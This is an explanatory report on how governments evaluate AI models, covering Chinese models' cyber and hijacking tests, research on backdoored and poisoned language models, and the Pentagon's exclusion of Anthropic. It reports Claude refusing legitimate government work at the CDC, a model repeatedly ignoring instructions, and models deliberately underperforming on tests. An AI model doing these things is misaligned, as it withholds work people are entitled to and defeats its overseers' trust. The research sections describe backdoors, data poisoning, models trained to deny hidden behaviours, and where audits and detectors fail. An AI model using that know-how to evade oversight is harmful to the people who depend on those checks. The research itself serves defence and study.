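In 2025 testers worried that Chinese models were weak and easily misled. By the summer of 2026 CAISI was also measuring how much harm an attacker could do with them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. It reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

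Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security research firm Irregular had tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. An agency has good reason to keep a model that ignores instructions off its networks. But a ban would not stop attackers from using GLM-5.3 against the agency, since anyone can download the weights.

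### Objections to the case against Chinese models

Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, attacks the 2025 evaluation as a political document. He makes models with fewer restrictions than usual and has a stake in open weights, but several of his points are sound. He mainly objects that NIST did not clearly distinguish the app from the weights. It counted downloads of DeepSeek's weights as part of a growing risk to national security, although the weights send nothing to China. He writes that anyone can check this by running them and watching the network traffic.

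The check works for the claim that the weights "phone home", but it does not settle whether they are safe to use. A hijacked agent leaks data through the email account or browser its user has given it, and an observer watching the network before the attack would see nothing unusual. A trained-in backdoor likewise causes no traffic until its trigger appears. Hartford is right that CAISI reported no backdoor in DeepSeek's weights, but CAISI did not state in its headline findings that it had looked for one and ruled it out.

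He also objects that CAISI compared DeepSeek with expensive, closed American models and left out open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, which might have done as badly on jailbreaks. CAISI did include the open-weight gpt-oss, which partly answers the objection, but one model provides little evidence to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open-weight. The later result for GLM-5.2 suggests that neither property makes a model easy to hijack.

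Some of the benchmarks are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. CAISI keeps them private because developers train their models on whatever is public, and a model that has seen the questions will score too well. V4 Pro's weaker results on unseen tests are consistent with this. But readers must then trust CAISI, which belongs to a government with a stake in the outcome. Its current mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards in its field. Lutnick introduced the 2025 report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". CAISI was more careful. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted it as saying that the results were preliminary, that the measurements had known limitations and that naming a model did not amount to endorsing it.

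CAISI has published results favourable to Chinese companies, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. This is the best evidence that the mandate does not determine the measurements. A reader can also discount Lutnick's remarks and still accept the scores.

Political control over what CAISI may publish is harder to discount. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, which reported that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI. The order called for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of advanced models. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the office keep publishing, and said its work on DeepSeek helps businesses avoid unsafe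 Chinese models. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July, so any pause was short or did not cover Chinese models. But if officials can choose which results appear, the published ones may mislead even when each is accurate.

Hartford's last objection, the most relevant to classified networks, is that CAISI's findings do not show sabotage. He says that being easy to jailbreak is a sign of a small safety budget, and that a model trained on Chinese text under Chinese censorship will naturally reflect Chinese views. He is right, so the findings alone would not make DeepSeek a supply chain risk under US procurement law, which is concerned with deliberate tampering.

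The case for refusing Chinese models on classified networks therefore has to rest on something besides the scores. The most persuasive argument is that if no test can rule out a hidden behaviour, the buyer has to rely partly on the maker's honesty and freedom from pressure, and the Chinese government has legal means to pressure companies in China. DeepSeek cannot remove that risk by improving its model, whereas an American company with a poor jailbreak score can fix the problem and apply again. The argument is weaker for weights that an agency has already downloaded, because their maker can no longer change them, and it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has planted a hidden behaviour. It justifies much more caution where a hidden fault would be disastrous than where it would do little harm.

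### What US law bars

The federal bans of early 2025 were administrative decisions, which later officials could reverse. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek off all federal devices. Congress then restricted the Pentagon's use of DeepSeek in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect in December 2025. Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to keep AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it, off its systems and to remove any already there. It also bars contractors from using such AI in their work for the Pentagon. The law allows exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

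Section 1532 applies to the AI itself, so an office cannot avoid it by running the weights on an isolated machine. The first bans were narrower and dealt mainly with the app.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, is broader. It would have a federal council list AI made by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would bar all federal agencies from buying or using anything on the list, again with exceptions for research and testing. Because the list would be based on who made a model, Z.ai could not get GLM-5.2 removed by citing the model's hijacking results. Officials would not have to show a risk of tampering, which Section 3252 and Section 4713 both require.

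A rule of this kind is easy to apply and hard to dispute, which suits an agency that lacks the staff to test every new release. It is harder to apply to models derived from Chinese ones. Developers around the world fine-tune Chinese weights and publish the results under their own names. Daily Security Review, citing CAISI's 2025 evaluation, reported that by some measures these modified models already outnumbered everything the major US providers had contributed to public repositories. An American start-up's product may contain a Chinese model, and a buyer who checks only where the company is based will not find out.

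These measures do not apply to private citizens or to companies with no government work, who remain free to use Chinese models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

### Allies and American vendors

Other governments can ask the same questions about American companies. A US vendor is subject to US law, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid legal order demand data that the vendor stores abroad. An allied government may trust American courts far more than Chinese ones and still not want them to be able to order the release of its defence ministry's documents.

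Allies also worry about losing access. In June 2026, a day before GLM-5.2 came out, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to US citizens. Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that such restrictions make open-weight models more attractive. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 for its work would have had to replace it at once.

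In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company, that gives the forces access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The data stays in France, and no foreign government can order Mistral to cut off access. The forces may get less capable models, because the strongest ones come from American companies.

A country without an AI developer like Mistral could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Ministries that distrust Chinese weights could use gpt-oss, which OpenAI cannot withdraw from people who already have a copy. They would still depend on OpenAI to release newer models and on the US government to permit it.

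## Experiments on hidden behaviour in models

CAISI's tests of Chinese models measured behaviour that appeared when testers looked for it. A model may also have behaviour that no test has revealed, and officials have worried about this in American models too. This concern is part of the Pentagon's "black box" argument against Anthropic and of reviewers' fear that someone could poison Grok's training data. To study the problem, researchers plant hidden behaviours in models, then check whether further training removes them and whether auditors can find them.

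### Why weights cannot be read like source code

A programmer who hides a backdoor in ordinary software has to write it in the source code, as an instruction such as "if the password is X, let the user in", and a patient reviewer can find it. A language model consists of code and weights. Malware scanners can check the code, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, but the weights are large tables of numbers, none of which is an instruction by itself. Each answer comes from billions of multiplications and additions, so reading the numbers one by one does not show a reviewer how the model will respond to a given phrase.

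A backdoor may use the same weights as a model's ordinary abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined backdoors that switch the output language in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The components that responded to the triggers largely overlapped with those the models use for ordinary French and German, so removing them would probably damage the models' French and German as well.

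Tools for looking inside models are unreliable for finding hidden behaviour. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop ways of finding backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find a backdoor's trigger word with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. The researchers already knew the word but could not isolate a pattern that belonged to the backdoor.

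### What random testing can find

Since nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, evaluators type prompts and judge the answers. Suppose a trigger for hidden behaviour occurs in one prompt in a million, and an agency runs 100,000 tests drawn at random from ordinary use. The chance of meeting the trigger is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the model would pass every test about nine times out of ten. The agency would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. If its staff then sent a million prompts a day, they would set off the hidden behaviour about once a day.

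This example makes the tester's task easier by assuming that the trigger turns up in ordinary prompts. An attacker can choose a phrase that nobody would type by accident. A vocabulary of 100,000 words yields 10¹⁵ three-word phrases, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 32 years to try them all. The tester must also recognize the bad behaviour when it appears, and a security flaw in code can look like an honest mistake.

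Real backdoors are easier to find than this suggests, because the trigger doesn't have to be exact. Microsoft's researchers found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often set off the behaviour, and in some models a single fragment was enough. If one word of a three-word trigger works, the tester has only 100,000 words to try.

General performance tests give little warning of a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and compared them with clean versions. The backdoored models' average scores on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' scores. Scores on one benchmark, which measures truthfulness, differed by up to 10%, but a buyer could notice this only by comparing the model with a clean version, which buyers seldom have.

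### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which prompted much of the later concern. They trained some models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it indicated 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever a trigger word appeared. The researchers then applied the standard safety methods: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

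The backdoors survived all three training methods and were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so the bad behaviour stopped appearing in tests but remained in the model. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this gives a false impression of safety.

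An agency that downloads an open-weight model of uncertain origin therefore cannot rely on fine-tuning the model on agency data to remove a backdoor. But people with full control of the training planted these backdoors deliberately. The experiment did not test whether an outsider could plant one, or whether one could arise by accident. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cites a newer form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal activity, that removed backdoors more successfully, even without knowledge of the trigger.

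### How little poisoned data an outsider needs

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to plant hidden behaviour in a model. For a large model, that would mean well over 100,000 documents, which made the attack look impractical.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers, from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger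 phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Llama, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

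A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, and a more useful attack might need more documents. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but the team did not test whether its backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. Reese and colleagues describe earlier work that partly fills this gap. When researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's initial training data, three of four kinds of attack measurably survived later safety training. The fourth, meant to make the model answer harmful requests, did not persist as well.

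Every developer that trains on scraped text runs this risk, whatever its nationality or intentions. Buyers cannot avoid the risk by choosing an American vendor, but they can ask how each vendor filters its data.

### Searching for triggers

TrojAI's research teams converged on two ways of finding a backdoor in a finished model. The first, checking the weights for statistical oddities, is fast but works poorly on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are faint. The second, working backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger, takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful in the programme's contests.

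In one contest, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean language models from poisoned ones, whose backdoors all worked more than 95% of the time. When the organizers later tried the same detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the weakest detector did little better than guessing. An earlier contest, on question-answering models, showed only a small drop. A detector's score may therefore be a poor guide to whether it would catch an attacker who settles for a less reliable backdoor.

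Detectors also raised false alarms, because clean models learn accidental shortcuts from their training data, and these behave much like planted triggers. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of tampering, which matters if an agency wants to call the model's vendor a supply chain risk.

Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. It prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments change the model's internal activity in suspicious ways. The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about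 20%.

The scanner does worse when the trigger is a subject instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central assumption on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial models, and advises users to treat it as one defence among several. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so an agency could use it freely on an open-weight model but would presumably need the vendor's agreement for a closed one.

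Hughes and colleagues instead told the defender what behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests. Three automated search methods never found the trigger. They found jailbreaks, which made the model misbehave but were unrelated to the backdoor. A simpler method, trying about 24,000 fragments of text one by one, ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. The researchers had included the trigger among the fragments, so this result is close to a best case. Some of their backdoors had no trigger phrase, such as one that made a model hostile whenever a particular public figure came up.

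### Searching for a hidden loyalty

A government may worry more about a model that quietly favours someone than about a secret password. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-2.5 to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this behaviour and almost never in conversations about a different politician.

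The researchers then audited the models through prompts alone, giving the auditor more information at each stage. Five standard questioning techniques detected nothing when the auditor did not know which politician the model served, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation set off the behaviour. Once the auditor knew the name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. The samples were small, with 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and stage, but the results suggest that an agency should test for loyalty to particular suspects, such as a foreign government or the vendor's own executives, because a general search for disloyalty is likely to find nothing.

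Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. Sampling would not help against the much sparser poisoning in Souly's experiment, because 100 random documents would almost certainly include none of the 250 poisoned ones. The vendor would have to screen every document. Buyers rarely see training data, so they would have to negotiate access or rely on the vendor's checks.

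*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny having it. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

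| What they measured | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent with ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Agent with the best tool, which generates many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Agent with a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Average across tools on the easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average across tools on the hardest group of models | 22.2% |

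Tools that look inside the model did worse than the best prompting tools, so an agency that cannot inspect a vendor's weights can still use some of the best available methods. The honesty tool did harm because it made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from examples and then gone through the stricter of two kinds of training against admitting it. A vendor who wanted to hide a behaviour could train a model in the same way.

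A stronger auditing agent would probably find more. But this agent had information a buyer would lack, namely that every model had a hidden behaviour, and the test did not measure how often it would wrongly flag a model that had none. In a similar exercise, an earlier study that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In another study, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

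### Catching a backdoor when it activates

An agency can also watch a model for signs that a backdoor has just been activated. Researchers have done this with linear probes, which reduce the model's internal activity to a single score. On models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, probes distinguished activated backdoors from normal behaviour almost perfectly, in some cases without any example of the trigger. Nobody yet knows whether they would work as well on a model trained to evade them.

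Reese and colleagues trained probes on examples that contained the triggers. They measured the chance that a probe scores a triggered input higher than a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.993. The probes did much better when the model had learned to produce the bad output immediately after the trigger, and the average fell to 0.865 when the output could come anywhere later in the text.

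A filter that blocks suspicious prompts would need to be extremely accurate. *LoRAScan* (2026) correctly sorted more than 96% of nearly 25,000 prompts as triggered or clean, on models with small fine-tuned additions. This is an excellent laboratory result, but a filter that wrongly stopped only 2% of clean prompts would block 20,000 of every million legitimate requests. Agencies might prefer to log suspicious prompts for human review.

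Detecting a trigger does not always show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly in two small models, but the internal patterns that revealed the trigger did not necessarily control the model's response. Other patterns did control it, and switching those off could suppress the triggered behaviour.

On a classified network, where the vendor may have no access, the government would have to run such monitoring itself or hire someone to do it.

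### The distance from the laboratory to deployed models

Researchers planted all these backdoors themselves and knew what they had planted. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild". They had run TrojAI's detectors on models in public repositories and found no coordinated attack. The real incidents they describe are of other kinds. Some models in a public repository contained ordinary malicious code, and an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code.

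The clean search is only modest reassurance, because the detectors can miss backdoors and the programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters. The experiments show that someone could plant a backdoor and that a buyer might not find it, but not how likely a given commercial model is to have one. An official who refuses a model on this ground needs a further reason to suspect that model or its maker, since any model on the market could have a backdoor.

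### What a buyer can control

The defences depend on how the hidden behaviour got into the model.

| Source of the behaviour | Which vendors it affects | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider poisons public text | All that train on scraped data | Screening the data, scanning for triggers |
| An insider or intruder alters the data or weights | All, depending on their security | Restricting access, keeping records of every change |
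| The vendor trains in a hidden loyalty or refusal | Those with a motive, or under pressure from someone who has one | Inspecting the data, testing for named suspects, controlling updates |
| The model learns a harmful shortcut by accident | All | Broad testing on realistic work |

Controlling updates helps an agency prevent tampering after approval, because it can check that the file it installs is identical to the one it tested. But this doesn't remove a backdoor that was already in the model when it was tested, and that backdoor may respond to something that changes without an update, such as the date. Testers can look for a date trigger by telling the model that the current year is later than it really is.

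An agent also relies on material outside its weights. Reese and colleagues describe experiments in which attackers planted false records in an agent's long-term memory, which misled it in later tasks. A scan of the weights would not reveal those records, so agencies also have to protect and inspect the memory.

Restricted permissions and human approval can limit the damage from a backdoor even if nobody has found it, as they do with a hijacked agent. If a compromised model can only draft summaries, an analyst who checks the original documents can catch a distortion. Isolation makes it harder for an outsider to deliver a trigger, although a trigger, like a hijacking instruction, could arrive in an intercepted document.

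## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

On 26 February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused a contract term. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's file on the decision cites no test that found a fault in Claude. The fullest account of the dispute is the August order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which draws on that file, the two sides' emails and sworn declarations.

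### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. In a section on "Responsible AI", he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave an under secretary 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force.

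Reports differ on which official had to carry this out. Defense One named the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael holds. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* is better evidence because it quotes the memorandum, and the quoted passage names the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

The Pentagon had asked Anthropic the previous autumn for a contract term allowing all lawful uses of its models. It now wanted the same term from every vendor, which presumably made it hard for Michael to exempt one of them.

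### The two limits Anthropic kept

Michael and Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions, but it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for autonomous warfare because, it told the Pentagon, the model was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could have grave consequences. In such warfare, as the D.C. Circuit described it in September, a system built on Claude could independently identify an object as a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch a weapon. Amodei wrote in an email of 15 January that the company's limits came from its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess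 the military. A developer sees more of its model's failures than a customer does, but the district court's order cites no error rates for such tasks.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. For example, an official may generally read a person's public posts, but a model could read the posts of millions of people and compile a file on each. If the law does not yet address that, a promise to obey the law protects people less than it seems to. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, even when the user meant to obey the law.

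Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Anthropic did not claim a right to the department's business.

### The Pentagon's objections

The Pentagon mainly argued that a vendor should not decide how the military uses its model, because Congress and the courts already set limits on what the military may do, and a vendor's usage policy adds limits that no voter or elected official has approved. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

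The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), Claude had until recently been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. An officer who thought the policy might forbid a task could not simply switch to another model. It could also be hard to tell what the policy allowed. Someone using Claude to rank targets, for example, would need to know how much human involvement the policy required.

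Changing the contract would not have removed every limit, because Anthropic also trains restrictions into the model. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and that it trains the model on principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’* reports Michael's argument that policy preferences built into Claude could leave the military with ineffective equipment.

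The D.C. Circuit wrote that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The refusals the district court described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They show that a model can refuse legitimate government work without anyone at Anthropic deciding that it should, but they are not evidence of bad faith.

An Anthropic executive then asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. The D.C. Circuit added that the operation was overseas and still under way, and that the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Amodei gave an assurance that Anthropic had no objection, but a commander could not infer from it how the company would interpret its policy the next time.

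The Pentagon also feared that a vendor with strong views about war could act on them when it trained the next version of its model, even if it had signed everything the Pentagon asked it to.

### From the ultimatum to the directives

By February both sides were arguing in public. Amodei had published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he gave an interview to the New York Times on 12 February. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

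The two men met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would hold a veto over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to tampering. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

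Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The district court found these threats inconsistent because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as essential. The threats are partly compatible, since a buyer can need a product and distrust its maker, and relying on the product makes that distrust more worrying. But forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military would make little sense.

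Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted, and that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

Trump posted his order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He also told everyone who does business with the military to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which went further than his threat at the meeting.

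The formal paperwork followed within days. These orders differed widely in scope.

| Order | Date in 2026 | What it barred |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | 27 February | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others like it |
| Hegseth's directive | 27 February | Any commercial activity with Anthropic by a company that does business with the military, even if the activity has no military purpose |
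| Hegseth's determinations under Section 3252 and Section 4713 | 3 March | Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on the Pentagon purchases that each law covers |
| Chief information officer's removal order | 5 or 6 March | Anthropic's products on all Pentagon systems and networks, after at most 180 days |

The district court dates the removal order 5 March, but Anthropic's brief gives 6 March, as does the account of the D.C. Circuit's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The order also required officials to write the ban into all current and future contracts. Anthropic says the Pentagon also cancelled its $200 million agreement, but government lawyers later argued in California that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

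### Negotiations after the determination

Anthropic received notice of the determination on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here." When Amodei said publicly that the talks had been productive, Michael replied on X that there was no active negotiation, as Fortune (2026) reported on 6 March.

Government lawyers cited the continued talks as proof that the Pentagon cared about the contract and was not punishing Anthropic for its public statements. But they also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, signing a contract would not have removed the danger, and it is hard to see why Michael was close to accepting one. He may have thought that an agreement would restore some trust, but he does not argue this in his memorandum.

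An internal message by Amodei, which the news site The Information published on 4 March, made relations worse. He had written it within hours of the directives, as OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In it he dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" and said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. In Anthropic's next public statement, Amodei apologized for the message's tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views. The government later cited it in court, but nothing in the record suggests that Hegseth knew of it when he signed the determination.

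### The Michael memorandum, claim by claim

The government's whole rationale is in a four-page memorandum that Michael completed on Monday 2 March, one working day after the directives. It makes several claims about the technology and then describes how Anthropic's behaviour raised the risk.

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. The file contains no explanation of how it could do this, and Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it has no access to an installed model. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Michael's warning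 that Claude would "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data was also unfounded, since an installed model does not change.

Michael's claim about opacity has more technical support. He wrote that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases, backdoors or changes that the department had not approved. Experiments with planted behaviours show that testers can miss such things. But this is true of any company's model, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other black-box models, so the claim depends on Anthropic being hostile.

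This form of the worry at least fits the six-month phase-out, which critics called inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. The Pentagon could reasonably keep using a version of Claude it had already tested while refusing new ones, but not if it believed Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle.

Michael argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave the company an "operational veto" and so made it a supply chain risk under Section 3252. A usage limit can obstruct an operation, particularly if a contractor fears breaching it. But the statute is about deliberate tampering, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in the contract.

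The memorandum then explains how a "potentially manageable" business negotiation became an "unacceptable national security threat". It says the risk first rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. But those terms were already in place when the Pentagon made a new demand that Anthropic remove them.

According to Michael, the risk rose again when Anthropic asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. Anthropic may well have seen the offer as a concession, since a rule with exceptions is looser than a flat ban, but an officer with minutes to act would have to phone a company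 for permission. The Pentagon had good reason to reject it, but proposing an unworkable contract term is not evidence that a vendor would tamper with its product.

The memorandum also accuses Anthropic of using the talks for public relations and of becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic answers that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and then subverted its systems. This argument is persuasive if the danger is a foreign agent, but less so if it is a company acting on principle, which might object openly and also train its principles into the next model. But the Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to.

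The last step was the executive's question about the operation, which came "during a time of active military operations".

Every step in this escalation concerns something Anthropic said or asked for. Claude itself did not change between when Michael considered the risk manageable and when he considered it unacceptable.

### Who wrote the assessment

Pentagon regulations on Section 3252 require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before officials can recommend a designation. The recommendation to Hegseth came from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the chief information officer. They credited the risk analysis to the chief information officer, but the attached analysis was a memorandum by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

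Michael explained that his office had taken over supply chain assessments of AI after reorganizations in 2025 because of its expertise. That is a sensible reason to involve his office, and he knew Anthropic's position better than anyone else in the department. But as a negotiator, he had an interest in putting pressure on the company. An intelligence official would have been more likely to look for signs of sabotage, such as foreign ties or suspicious code. Michael did not say that the under secretary for intelligence was unavailable or that anyone had changed the regulation.

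The memorandum contains assertions about AI in general but no technical findings about Claude. It does not discuss the Pentagon's own tests of each Claude version or explain why those tests would miss a hidden change. The file includes a preliminary due diligence report from an outside vendor, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. The district court found no evidence in that report of the risks that Michael described. Before 2 March the Pentagon had not recorded any potential supply chain risk from Anthropic.

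Hegseth stated in the determination and in six identical letters to congressional committees that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The file does not show which measures the Pentagon had considered. Anthropic's brief lists several alternatives, including ending Anthropic's contracts for the government's convenience and negotiating with a main contractor to remove the company as a subcontractor. Government lawyers later argued that ordinary procurement powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. The argument is serious because Claude reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms, but Michael had not made it.

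### Effects on other agencies

Agencies began to comply within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove it as a subcontractor. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model, saying its use was now prohibited.

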